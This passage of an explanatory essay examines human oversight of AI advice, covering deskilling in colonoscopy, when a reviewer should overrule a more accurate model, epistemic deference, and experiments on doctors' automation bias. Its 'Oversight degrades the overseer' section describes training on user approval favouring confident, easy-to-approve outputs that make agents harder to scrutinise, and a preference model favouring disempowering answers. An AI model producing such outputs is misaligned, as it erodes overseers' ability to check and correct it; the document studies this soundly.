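In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average where users seemed to have acted against their values, but stayed high where users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, presumably because they still believed them. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also grew between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic says it cannot tell why, though different people may have been giving feedback.

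These rates are rough. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a rating of "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe". The company that makes Claude also carried out much of the work. The people in these conversations were mostly dealing with their own lives rather than reviewing decisions about others, so the results provide little evidence about how often a doctor or judge surrenders her judgement to an AI adviser. They do show that some people ask to have decisions made for them and are pleased with the result, so user satisfaction is a poor sign that an adviser is supporting agency.

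### Evidence of lost skill

None of this measures the ability to do the task unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills after using AI. That study was *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025).

Four Polish clinics introduced AI polyp-detection software at the end of 2021 as part of a randomised trial, and from then on used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with those done on days it was off in the three months after. The nineteen doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds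 at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous). Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

The rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

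The study is observational, though, and something other than the doctors may have changed. On days when the software was on, the clinics found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is also lower than the 28.4 per cent they found before the software was introduced. That difference could be chance. If it is real, either the doctors' own detection had declined by more than the software made up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The second explanation is plausible because Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The fall was also larger at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually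 high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed.

In a letter to the journal, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention to others, such as exposing the whole bowel wall to the camera. They regard this as unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the skills people need if the automation is missing or misleading. Reallocation is a reasonable possibility, but the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else. In a letter published alongside van de Sande's, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that doctors look for the software's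 markings instead of polyps. Budzyń and two of his co-authors replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field needs trials to establish whether the effect is real.

The Norwegian trial that showed a benefit for less experienced doctors also measured doctors' performance after the software was removed. The less experienced doctors then found polyps of five millimetres or more in 36.3 per cent of examinations, up from 31.9 per cent at the start. Most of that gain disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination, because three doctors who had started with below-average rates did very few examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors' rate fell from 28.3 to 27.2 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant, so the trial found no lasting loss or gain in skill.

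This is not a direct rebuttal, because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade after the software is removed. The experienced Norwegians had also gained nothing from the software, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose anything. The less experienced group were on average almost two years into the study by the last phase, and ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same difficulty about research by Okumura and co-workers, who saw no decline in unassisted detection over three years.

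Still, the Norwegian figures make a large and lasting loss less likely. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31 per cent lower after exposure to AI. The Norwegian confidence intervals extend only to a reduction of about 24 per cent for experienced doctors and 21 per cent for the others. A smaller loss remains possible, and the Norwegian study counted polyps above a certain size rather than adenomas.

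Doctors who learn with AI from the beginning may never acquire the skill at all. But Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that AI-assisted training improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. The study covered only six endoscopists, but it suggests that software can teach a skill as well as replace it.

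### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents similarly weakens the abilities people need for supervision, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them. A user who has to keep approving its requests gets tired, starts to approve them without reading, and then looks for shortcuts. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Because the agent does the work, the user also gets less practice in seeking evidence and weighing alternatives, and over time she becomes worse at judging the quality of the work.

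AI systems can also create a feedback loop, because developers often train and evaluate them using people's approval. If a tired user approves whatever reads smoothly, and a developer counts her approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to approve without checking. The next version is then harder to scrutinise, even though nobody intended this. Sharma and colleagues found some evidence for one part of this loop. A preference model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer, sometimes favoured the more disempowering answer, even though its developers had explicitly trained it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Nobody has yet shown that the whole loop occurs when people oversee AI agents.

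The slogan conflates lost concentration with lost skill, which need different remedies. A break may help a user who stops reading approval requests after three hours, but it will not help one who can no longer follow the code. It is also slightly odd to blame reviewing itself, since reviewing an agent's work could keep a user's skills sharp if she worked through a good share of the cases herself. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, her skills degrade because she approves work that she no longer does. Much of their evidence on lasting loss is preliminary or comes from other settings, including users' own reports and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model.

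They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorise as they come up, which demands much more of her. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt while agents keep changing. These arguments are persuasive about the difficulty of the task, but less so about whether the damage is permanent. Testing that would take studies that follow the same people for years.

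### Which skills can people give up?

Losing a skill is not always a loss of agency. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. She can still go where she wants, and she has time for other things. Gutoreva and colleagues observe that writing and arithmetic aids often led people to reorganise their mental work without any general decline. They blame decline on unstructured delegation, where AI takes over evaluation and people get no new role.

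The reply works well for navigation partly because a driver who knows nothing about stars can still tell from the road signs that GPS has taken her to the wrong town. Helen has no similar check when she reads a scan. She would need her skill at reading scans to notice the model's mistake, so if she gives up that skill, she also loses her means of finding out that she still needed it.

How much the doctor has to do herself depends on the kind of mistake the software makes. If it marks a harmless fold in the bowel as a polyp, she only has to look at the marked spot and decide, which she practices every day. If it misses a polyp, she will find it only if she has been searching the whole bowel herself. Routine use of the software gives her less reason to keep searching than to keep checking marked spots, so she may remain good at dismissing false alarms while getting worse at finding what the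 software overlooked. Anyone who judged her only by the false alarms she rejected would think she was an excellent reviewer and miss this decline.

Someone who defends giving up the skill can reply that Helen doesn't have to be the one who checks the model. The hospital could compare the model's diagnoses with later scans and operations, run a second model built in a different way, or keep a few specialists who read scans without AI. These audits might well find more errors than a tired doctor does. But they mostly find them afterwards, which helps later patients but not the one whose bleed the model missed. The hospital also needs specialists who can judge disputed cases, and they must have learned to read scans themselves.

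The reply is even weaker in court, because no later outcome shows whether a judge was right to jail a defendant, so an audit cannot fully replace her judgement. If she has lost the habit of assessing defendants without a risk score, nobody may be able to notice when the score is wrong about a particular defendant.

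## When a reviewer should overrule a more accurate machine

Suppose the hospital's model reads head scans correctly more often than Ruth does. If she accepts every output, her patients get the same diagnoses they would have got without her. If she overrules some, she will correct a few of the model's mistakes but also turn some correct diagnoses into wrong ones. Since the model is usually right, she has far more opportunities to do harm than good. It is not obvious that the hospital should ever want her to overrule it.

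### Counting good and bad overrides

Suppose the model classifies 1,000 scans as either showing a bleed or not, and gets 900 right. Ruth reverses 60 of its 100 errors, but she also reverses 90 of its 900 correct outputs. That leaves 900 + 60 − 90 = 870 correct diagnoses, 30 fewer than the model got alone.

With a catch rate of 60 per cent, Ruth raises accuracy only if she reverses fewer than 60 of the 900 correct outputs, or under 6.7 per cent. This limit is lower for a more accurate machine. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, it makes ten errors in 1,000 scans and she catches six, so she must reverse fewer than six of the 990 correct outputs, or about 0.6 per cent. In general, if the machine's accuracy is *a* and the reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors, she raises accuracy only if she reverses a share of the correct outputs smaller than *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*.

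This is the same as requiring that more than half of her overrides be right. Ruth overruled the model 150 times and was right 60 times, or 40 per cent. A hospital that plants wrong outputs among practice cases would miss this problem if it counted only the ones she catches. It also needs to count the correct outputs she reverses.

So far every mistake has counted the same, but a missed bleed is usually much worse than a false alarm. Suppose the hospital judges a missed bleed to be 20 times as bad. Suppose also that 40 of the model's 100 errors are missed bleeds and 60 are false alarms. If a false alarm is one unit of harm, the model alone causes 40 × 20 + 60 = 860 units. Now suppose Ruth overrules the model only when it finds no bleed. She catches 24 of the 40 missed bleeds and raises 90 new false alarms. The number of correct diagnoses falls from 900 to 834, but the harm falls from 860 units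 to 470.

At that ratio, Ruth should treat a patient as bleeding whenever the probability of a bleed is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8 per cent. To dismiss a bleed the model has flagged, she needs to be more than 95 per cent sure it isn't there.

But the hospital could apply the same ratio without Ruth by setting the model to flag every scan above 4.8 per cent. Unequal harms from errors are a reason for human review only if the machine's cut-off doesn't account for them, or for how they vary between patients. For example, an operation may be far more dangerous for one patient than for another.

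### Combining two judgements

Ruth can't work out from these totals what to do when she disagrees with the model about a particular scan. Suppose the model is right 90 per cent of the time and Ruth, reading alone, is right 80 per cent. Half the scans show a bleed, and each reader is equally accurate on scans with and without one. Their mistakes are independent, so Ruth is no more likely to misread a scan the model got wrong than one it got right.

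The model is right and Ruth is wrong on 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 per cent of scans. Ruth is right and the model is wrong on 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 per cent. They therefore disagree on 26 per cent of scans, and the model is right on 69 per cent (18/26) of those.

When Ruth disagrees with the model, confidence in its answer should fall from 90 to 69 per cent. But if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the model's answer is still the better bet. This would be true even if her mistakes overlapped less with the model's. In every 1,000 scans the model gets 100 more right than she does, so it has to be right in 100 more of their disagreements than she is. Even if she correctly read every scan that the model got wrong, she would still be wrong in two-thirds of their disagreements. She can improve on the model only by choosing which disagreements to act on.

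One way to choose when to overrule the model is by its confidence. Suppose it estimates only a 60 per cent chance that its answer about a scan is right, and such estimates are accurate. The chance that Ruth is right and the model is wrong is now 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. So when they disagree about a scan like this, Ruth is right 73 per cent of the time.

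This can make the pair better than either reader alone. Say the model is right on 780 of 800 easy scans and 120 of 200 uncertain ones, which gives the same 900 in total. If the hospital accepts the model's answers on the easy scans and Ruth's on the uncertain ones, it gets 780 + 160 = 940 right. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy, and consider it a more demanding aim for oversight than catching errors or taking over when a system reaches the limit of its competence. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) describes synergy as well documented when a statistical procedure combines independent human and AI judgements. People who see the machine's advice and combine it with their own judgement in their heads often do worse.

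The calculation assumes that Ruth is still right 80 per cent of the time on the scans that are difficult for the model. She may not be, since a blurred image is hard for anyone to read. If her accuracy on those 200 scans fell below 60 per cent, giving them to her would make the results worse.

A reviewer can also be justified in overruling the machine when she is probably wrong, if one kind of error does much more harm than the other. If the model finds no bleed and Ruth thinks she sees one, the chance that she is right is 31 per cent on the figures above, far higher than the 4.8 per cent threshold. She should act, perhaps by ordering another scan. But the result depends heavily on how common bleeds are. If only one patient in twenty has one, the chance of a bleed after the same disagreement is 2.3 per cent, and she should accept the model's answer.

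A less accurate reviewer is useful when she has information independent of the machine's and can tell when the machine is unsure. She is also useful when one mistake is so much worse than the other that even a small chance that she is right is worth acting on.

### The broken leg

The best-known example of independent information comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with statistical formulas in the 1950s. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone learns that he has just broken his leg. A sensible person would disregard the formula, even if it had outperformed them for years. Broken legs are so rare that the data behind the formula may not have included one.

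The broken leg justifies an override because it is easy to verify, missing from the formula and almost decisive. Few facts about a patient or defendant have all three features. To bring a 90 per cent prediction down to even odds, a new fact must be nine times as likely if the prediction is wrong as if it is right. For a 99 per cent prediction, it must be 99 times as likely.

Ruth's discovery that her patient takes blood thinners is a weaker case. Suppose blood thinners double the odds of a bleed and the model did not have the patient's drug list. If the model's estimate was 3 per cent, the new figure is just under 6 per cent, which is above the threshold, so she should act. If the estimate was 2 per cent, the new figure is about 4 per cent, which is below it. If the model did have the drug list, doubling the odds would count the same fact twice.

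A reviewer who is allowed to override the machine for broken legs may see them too often. A judge might count a defendant's apparent remorse as one, although remorse is hard to verify and may predict very little. The philosophers Bishop and Trout, drawing on research about prediction rules, argue that experts making high-stakes judgements would often do better to ignore most of the evidence, and should sometimes hand their caseload to a formula that a clever eight-year-old could work out. That is good advice for a judge whose exceptions are usually mistaken, but she can follow it and still make an exception when a defendant's file belongs to someone else.

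### Deferring to an authority

Philosophers have a similar dispute about how to respond to someone who knows more than you do. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski defends preemption, the view that an authority's belief gives me a reason to share it, and that this reason "replaces my other reasons" (quoted in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*). She adapts the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, and allows that an authority can be a person, an object or even a strategy. On the rival "total evidence" view, I should give the authority's opinion a lot of weight, but consider it along with everything else I know.

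The main argument for preemption is the authority's track record. If the authority is right more often than I am, mixing in my own opinion seems likely to make me wrong more often. Ruth's 870 correct diagnoses are an example of this, but they only show that she weighed the evidence badly. If the model is 69 per cent likely to be right when she disagrees with it, weighing the evidence properly gives the same answer as deferring. But preemption seems to leave her 90 per cent confident in that answer rather than 69, so she might not order a second scan when the lower figure would justify one.

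Constantin and Grundmann defend a more limited version in *Epistemic Authority*. They argue that an authority's belief normally results from a better evaluation of the layperson's own evidence, so she should stop relying on that evidence directly. This is plausible for the scan, which Ruth and the model both examine. But the argument gives her no reason to set aside a broken leg, which the model never evaluated.

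Critics also object that preemption can undermine understanding. Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, calls it a "Hobbesian approach" with problematic results. Taken literally, it would require Ruth to replace her own reasons, the strip on the scan and the blood thinners, with the single reason that the model found a bleed. Like Helen, she would then have the right diagnosis but be unable to explain why it is right.

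Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the dispute to AI systems that are reliable enough to count as authorities. He thinks the usual objections to preemption become stronger, partly because such systems don't show the hesitation or faulty reasoning by which people notice that a human expert is out of her depth. He proposes that users should defer by default but withhold deference in four situations:

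1. The question lies outside the domain in which the system has a proven record, as when a hospital uses a model validated on adults to read a child's scan.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This sensible checklist rules out overrides based only on Ruth's different reading of the same image, because she is not comparably reliable. Although Lange presents it as a total evidence view, Ruth would usually do the same thing under it as under preemption. It also sets no threshold for how strong her independent reasons have to be, and blood thinners and a broken leg both satisfy the fourth condition. Lange's *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare* weights AI outputs in proportion to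 their demonstrated reliability, which is closer to the odds calculation.

Lange argues that his view gives a purely epistemic reason for human oversight, because someone has to notice when one of the four situations arises. He also expects this oversight to preserve experts' skills, but if exceptions are rare, a doctor who defers by default gets little practice at spotting them.

### The control problem

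All this assumes that the reviewer keeps paying attention. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) call people's tendency to become complacent or too deferential when they supervise a reliable automated system the "control problem". They build on the work of Bainbridge, who asked how a human is supposed to know which of a computer's decisions to accept if an organisation uses the computer because human judgement isn't good enough.

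Zerilli and colleagues divide the problem into four parts. The system may work too fast or in too complicated a way for the person supervising it to follow. She can't concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens. She comes to assume that the system is infallible. Her skill fades because she no longer uses it. They focus on the third part, which they think training does little to change.

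On their account, the most dangerous systems are good enough for people to trust but still make serious mistakes. People stay alert when a system is plainly unreliable, and a nearly perfect one does little damage when they stop checking. As the model's accuracy rises from 90 to 99 per cent, Ruth meets an error once in a hundred scans instead of once in ten. She then has less reason to stay alert, and it takes fewer mistaken reversals for her overrides to do more harm than good.

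They recommend that organisations generally avoid using a decision tool for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than a human at the task. If it isn't, an organisation can break the task into parts, automate those that a machine does almost perfectly and have people do the rest without the tool. Once a system is good enough, they think it hardly matters if people accept its outputs without much thought. That seems right for accuracy. In 1,000 diagnoses, a 99 per cent accurate model makes ten errors. A conscientious reviewer who corrects six of them but reverses just 2 per cent of the correct outputs adds about 20 new errors. But a hospital that lets its reviewers accept outputs without much thought can no longer claim that they are there to catch errors.

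Their main example of a better division of labour is a system that New Zealand's public accident insurer was planning in 2018. The insurer receives about two million claims a year and accepts around 96 per cent of them. The software could accept a simple claim, such as one for stitches after a cut, but it could not decline any. It passed incomplete, unusual or complex claims to staff, who decided those instead of checking the ones it had accepted. The software's mistakes could therefore cost the insurer money but could not deprive an injured person of cover.

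The design works because accepting a doubtful claim does little harm. A hospital can't copy it as easily, since wrongly reporting a bleed and missing one can both injure the patient. A court could let software recommend release but never detention, though a mistaken release can also have a victim.

### New cases and disputed values

The 90 per cent figure describes the cases used to test the machine. In the 1940s the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to applying such figures to individuals. He argued that if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. Meehl quoted the passage in his book on prediction. The usual reply, that past frequencies are still the best guide unless somebody can say how this person differs from the others, assumes that new cases resemble the old ones.

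A new scanner or a different mix of patients can break that assumption. If the model's accuracy fell from 90 to 75 per cent while Ruth's stayed at 80, she would become the better reader, and a policy of deferring to the model would do harm. She might not notice the change from any single scan, but the hospital could, because if their mistakes are independent, the two would disagree on 35 per cent of scans instead of 26. The rise would not show which of them had got worse, but it would be a good reason to check the outcomes. This comparison only works if Ruth records her own reading before she sees the model's.

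Accuracy is harder to measure in court because no one sees what a detained defendant would have done if released. A risk score can therefore be checked only against the people judges released, who may differ from those they detained.

Even if risk were measured perfectly, judges could still disagree about how bad each kind of error is. Suppose two judges accept that a defendant has a 60 per cent chance of reoffending if released. The first thinks that detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble is as bad as releasing someone who reoffends, so she detains anyone above 50 per cent. The second thinks wrongful detention is twice as bad, so she detains only above 67 per cent and releases him. If the software recommends detention, the second judge overrules it without disputing its prediction, and the software's greater accuracy does not settle whether she is wrong to do so.

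Gaube and colleagues include judgements about justice and fairness in human oversight, so on their account this is part of the judge's job. That doesn't mean each judge should choose her own ratio, because two defendants with the same risk could then go to jail or go home depending on who heard the case. A legislature could debate one threshold in public and apply it to everyone. The judge would still have to consider whether that threshold suited the person in front of her. Whether the defendant is owed a human decision is a separate question from how accurate that decision would be.

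## What experiments show about people who check AI advice

Ruth's 60 good and 90 bad overrides were hypothetical, but researchers have measured how real doctors, judges and recruiters use AI advice, sometimes by planting errors in it and counting how many people accept them. Many recent experiments involve doctors, who are convenient to study because researchers can write medical cases with known right answers.

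### Better than the person, or better than both

Saying that AI advice "helps" can mean that people do better with it than without it, or that they also do better than the AI alone. Suppose doctors diagnose 75 per cent of cases correctly on their own, a model diagnoses 90 per cent, and doctors who use the model diagnose 85 per cent. A hospital would gain by giving its doctors the model, but it would get even more correct diagnoses by using the model without them. The doctors would improve on the model's accuracy only if they scored above 90 per cent with it.

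Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone applied this stricter standard in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. They compared each combination of a human and an AI system with whichever of the two did better alone. On average the combination did worse, by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.23). The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. It also did worse in tasks that involved making decisions than in those that involved creating content.

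Those AI systems are old now, but the pattern weakens the argument that human oversight improves accuracy. As AI improves, it will outperform people at more tasks, and human involvement tended to lower performance on tasks where AI was better.

Berger and colleagues re-analysed the same experiments and argue that most of them gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical participant had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether each answer was right. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis included a condition with feedback. People and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone when there was feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly worse when there was none (g = −0.17), but neither figure is clearly different from zero.

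The gap between experiments with and without feedback was wider where the AI explained its answers. With explanations, g was 0.30 when people got feedback and −0.31 when they didn't, and only the negative figure is clearly different from zero. Perhaps an explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing, and people discount it only if they later find out that the answer was wrong. But none of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. The 0.30 also rests on only 24 comparisons.

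### Doctors with advice that is usually right

A doctor can have access to a very good model and gain almost nothing from it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

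One proposed explanation was that the doctors didn't know how to question the model effectively. Some of the same researchers, from Stanford, Microsoft and elsewhere, therefore wrote instructions for GPT-4 to work with doctors in a more structured way. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) describes their trial, in which the doctor and the AI each analysed a case. The AI then combined the two analyses in a table that marked disagreements and listed evidence for and against each diagnosis.

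Seventy doctors, nearly all of them in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The 27 who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own scored 85 per cent. The other 43 scored 75 per cent on their own and 82 per cent after seeing the AI's analysis. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, which was not significantly different from the scores of the doctors who used it. So the new design helped doctors much more than plain access to GPT-4 had, but the trial gives no evidence that the doctors improved on the AI.

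The AI's analysis also did some harm that the average doesn't show. Among the doctors who answered first, it raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. They used an assistant called CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites the passages behind its answer. In this test, it ran on Llama-4 Scout. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer to each and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and changed 23 of their 521 right answers to wrong ones.

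These doctors would have done even better by accepting all of CORA's answers. In 171 decisions the doctor had been wrong and CORA was right, and in 48 it was the other way round. Accepting every answer would therefore have made 521 + 171 − 48 = 644 of the 736 decisions correct, or 87.5 per cent.

| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
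| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5%, from their counts |

*AI Consilium* (2026), which surveys this research, describes a similar result for treatment decisions. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it, but took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. *AI Consilium* also warns of a substantial risk of publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish positive results more readily than negative ones.

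When a doctor and an AI disagree, the doctor can add accuracy only by judging correctly whether to accept the AI's answer, and the dermatologists used CORA's citations to make that judgement. When they had been wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer 77 per cent of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34 per cent if they thought none did. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did.

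The citations were a useful sign of whether CORA was right. It was right on 93 per cent of the questions where most of the doctors who checked thought a citation supported its answer, and on 66 per cent of the others. But the doctors relied on the citations too heavily. In the 75 cases where no citation seemed to support CORA and only one of CORA and the doctor was right, CORA was right 50 times. When the doctors resisted its advice in these cases, they kept 23 right answers but missed 33 corrections. However, the doctors judged the citations themselves, so a doctor who already found an answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it.

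The earlier arithmetic assumed that Ruth's mistakes are independent of the model's, and we can also use Chanda and colleagues' counts to check that assumption. The doctor and CORA were both wrong in 44 decisions, compared with about 27 expected if their mistakes had been independent. Some questions were presumably hard for both. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that this overlap determines whether a second reader makes patients safer, and recommends that health systems measure it before they rely on a doctor and a model to catch each other's errors.

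### Doctors with advice that is wrong

Researchers in aviation first described automation bias, and others later found it in doctors who used decision software. The term covers both accepting a machine's wrong output and missing something because the machine did not flag it, but the experiments mostly test the first. Someone who sensibly defers to a system that is right nine times in ten will also accept its errors, so accepting a wrong output does not prove bias. Results are more telling when people followed the machine despite having good evidence against it.

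According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest estimate comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right. They did much better than the inexperienced radiologists when it was wrong, but still rated only 46 per cent correctly.

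Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The doctors had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got sound recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

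The doctors who received sound recommendations scored 84.9 per cent, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the flawed recommendations lowered scores only on the three cases with errors, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may be because the second group missed out on helpful advice, not because the errors harmed their performance. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected more broadly in a reply that bad information from any source has this effect. A doctor would presumably also do worse with a textbook that contained planted errors. This is a good reason not to conclude that doctors are especially vulnerable to errors from machines. It is less reassuring about oversight, because hospitals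 present their doctors as the safeguard against errors in AI advice, but not against errors in textbooks.

Learners may gain too little from good AI advice to offset the harm from bad advice. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. When the explanations were misleading, the students' confidence did not predict whether they were right.

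*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports a better average result. Average accuracy rose among 185 medical students who used AI, most among those who had started with low scores. Sixty-five students improved and 26 got worse. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. They seem to have known that the AI had changed their minds without knowing whether it had made them more accurate.

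### When a system stops working

A hospital may also count on its doctors to notice that a model has broken down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with recorded heart sounds. Their 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from what they took to be an AI system. The instructions described the system as 96 per cent accurate in validation.

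The researchers had edited the advice so that it got worse during the session. It was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed a picture of a different recording's sound wave, as a further clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block of ten to 58 per cent in the last. They did worse than the AI in the first block, so their involvement lowered accuracy there, but they did better than the AI in the later blocks. Even when every recommendation was wrong, they rejected more than half of them, which is a success for the human check. But they did worse in these blocks than participants did without any advice, so switching the AI off would have prevented more errors than having people review its advice.

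Few participants noticed that the AI had become less reliable. After the session, only 6 of the 48 mentioned it, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the advice. Their first classifications remained as accurate as before, but they became less confident in them. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's reported accuracy led people to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the AI.

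Participants in this experiment never learned which answers were right, but in practice doctors often see how their patients do, which might correct misplaced trust. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors this kind of feedback in two experiments about an imaginary disease.

In the first experiment, 105 doctors each saw 60 fictitious patients. An "AI" had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. Each doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. Whatever the label, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it.

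The doctors gave the drug to 89 per cent of the patients labelled "high" and 56 per cent of those labelled "low". At the end they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating was 50 for both. If these had been real patients, many of those labelled "low" would have missed a drug that worked just as well for them.

In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug did nothing, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78 per cent of the patients with the "high" label and 37 per cent of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating was zero.

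In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three of the 30 patients with the "high" label untreated, too few to learn how such patients did without the drug. Doctors could still have noticed that treated patients recovered equally often under both labels, although random variation in a few dozen patients would have made this harder to see.

This result qualifies the hope that feedback will teach people when to trust an AI system. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that people learn less from noisy or delayed feedback, and a drug that cures 70 per cent of patients gives noisy feedback, as do many real treatments. A radiologist who learns from an operation whether there was a bleed gets clearer feedback than a doctor who has to work out from a run of recoveries whether a label means anything.

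The task was also highly artificial. Vinas and colleagues recruited the doctors through the survey website Prolific, and the doctors knew nothing about each patient except the label. The instructions did not describe the AI as validated or experimental, and people might have doubted an experimental system sooner.

### Remedies

One possible remedy for overreliance on AI is to make reviewers think for themselves before they see its answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means using procedures that interrupt quick acceptance and require deliberate thought. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in *To Trust or to Think* that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites an older trial, with medical students and no AI, in which cognitive forcing did not reduce diagnostic errors.

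The recent trials with doctors are discouraging. When all the advice about heart sounds was wrong, participants who had to classify each sound before seeing the advice were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the advice first. Those who classified first gave up many of their correct answers after seeing the advice. This result doesn't suggest that cognitive forcing helps, but it is only weak evidence that it does harm, because each group had just 24 people and scores varied widely.

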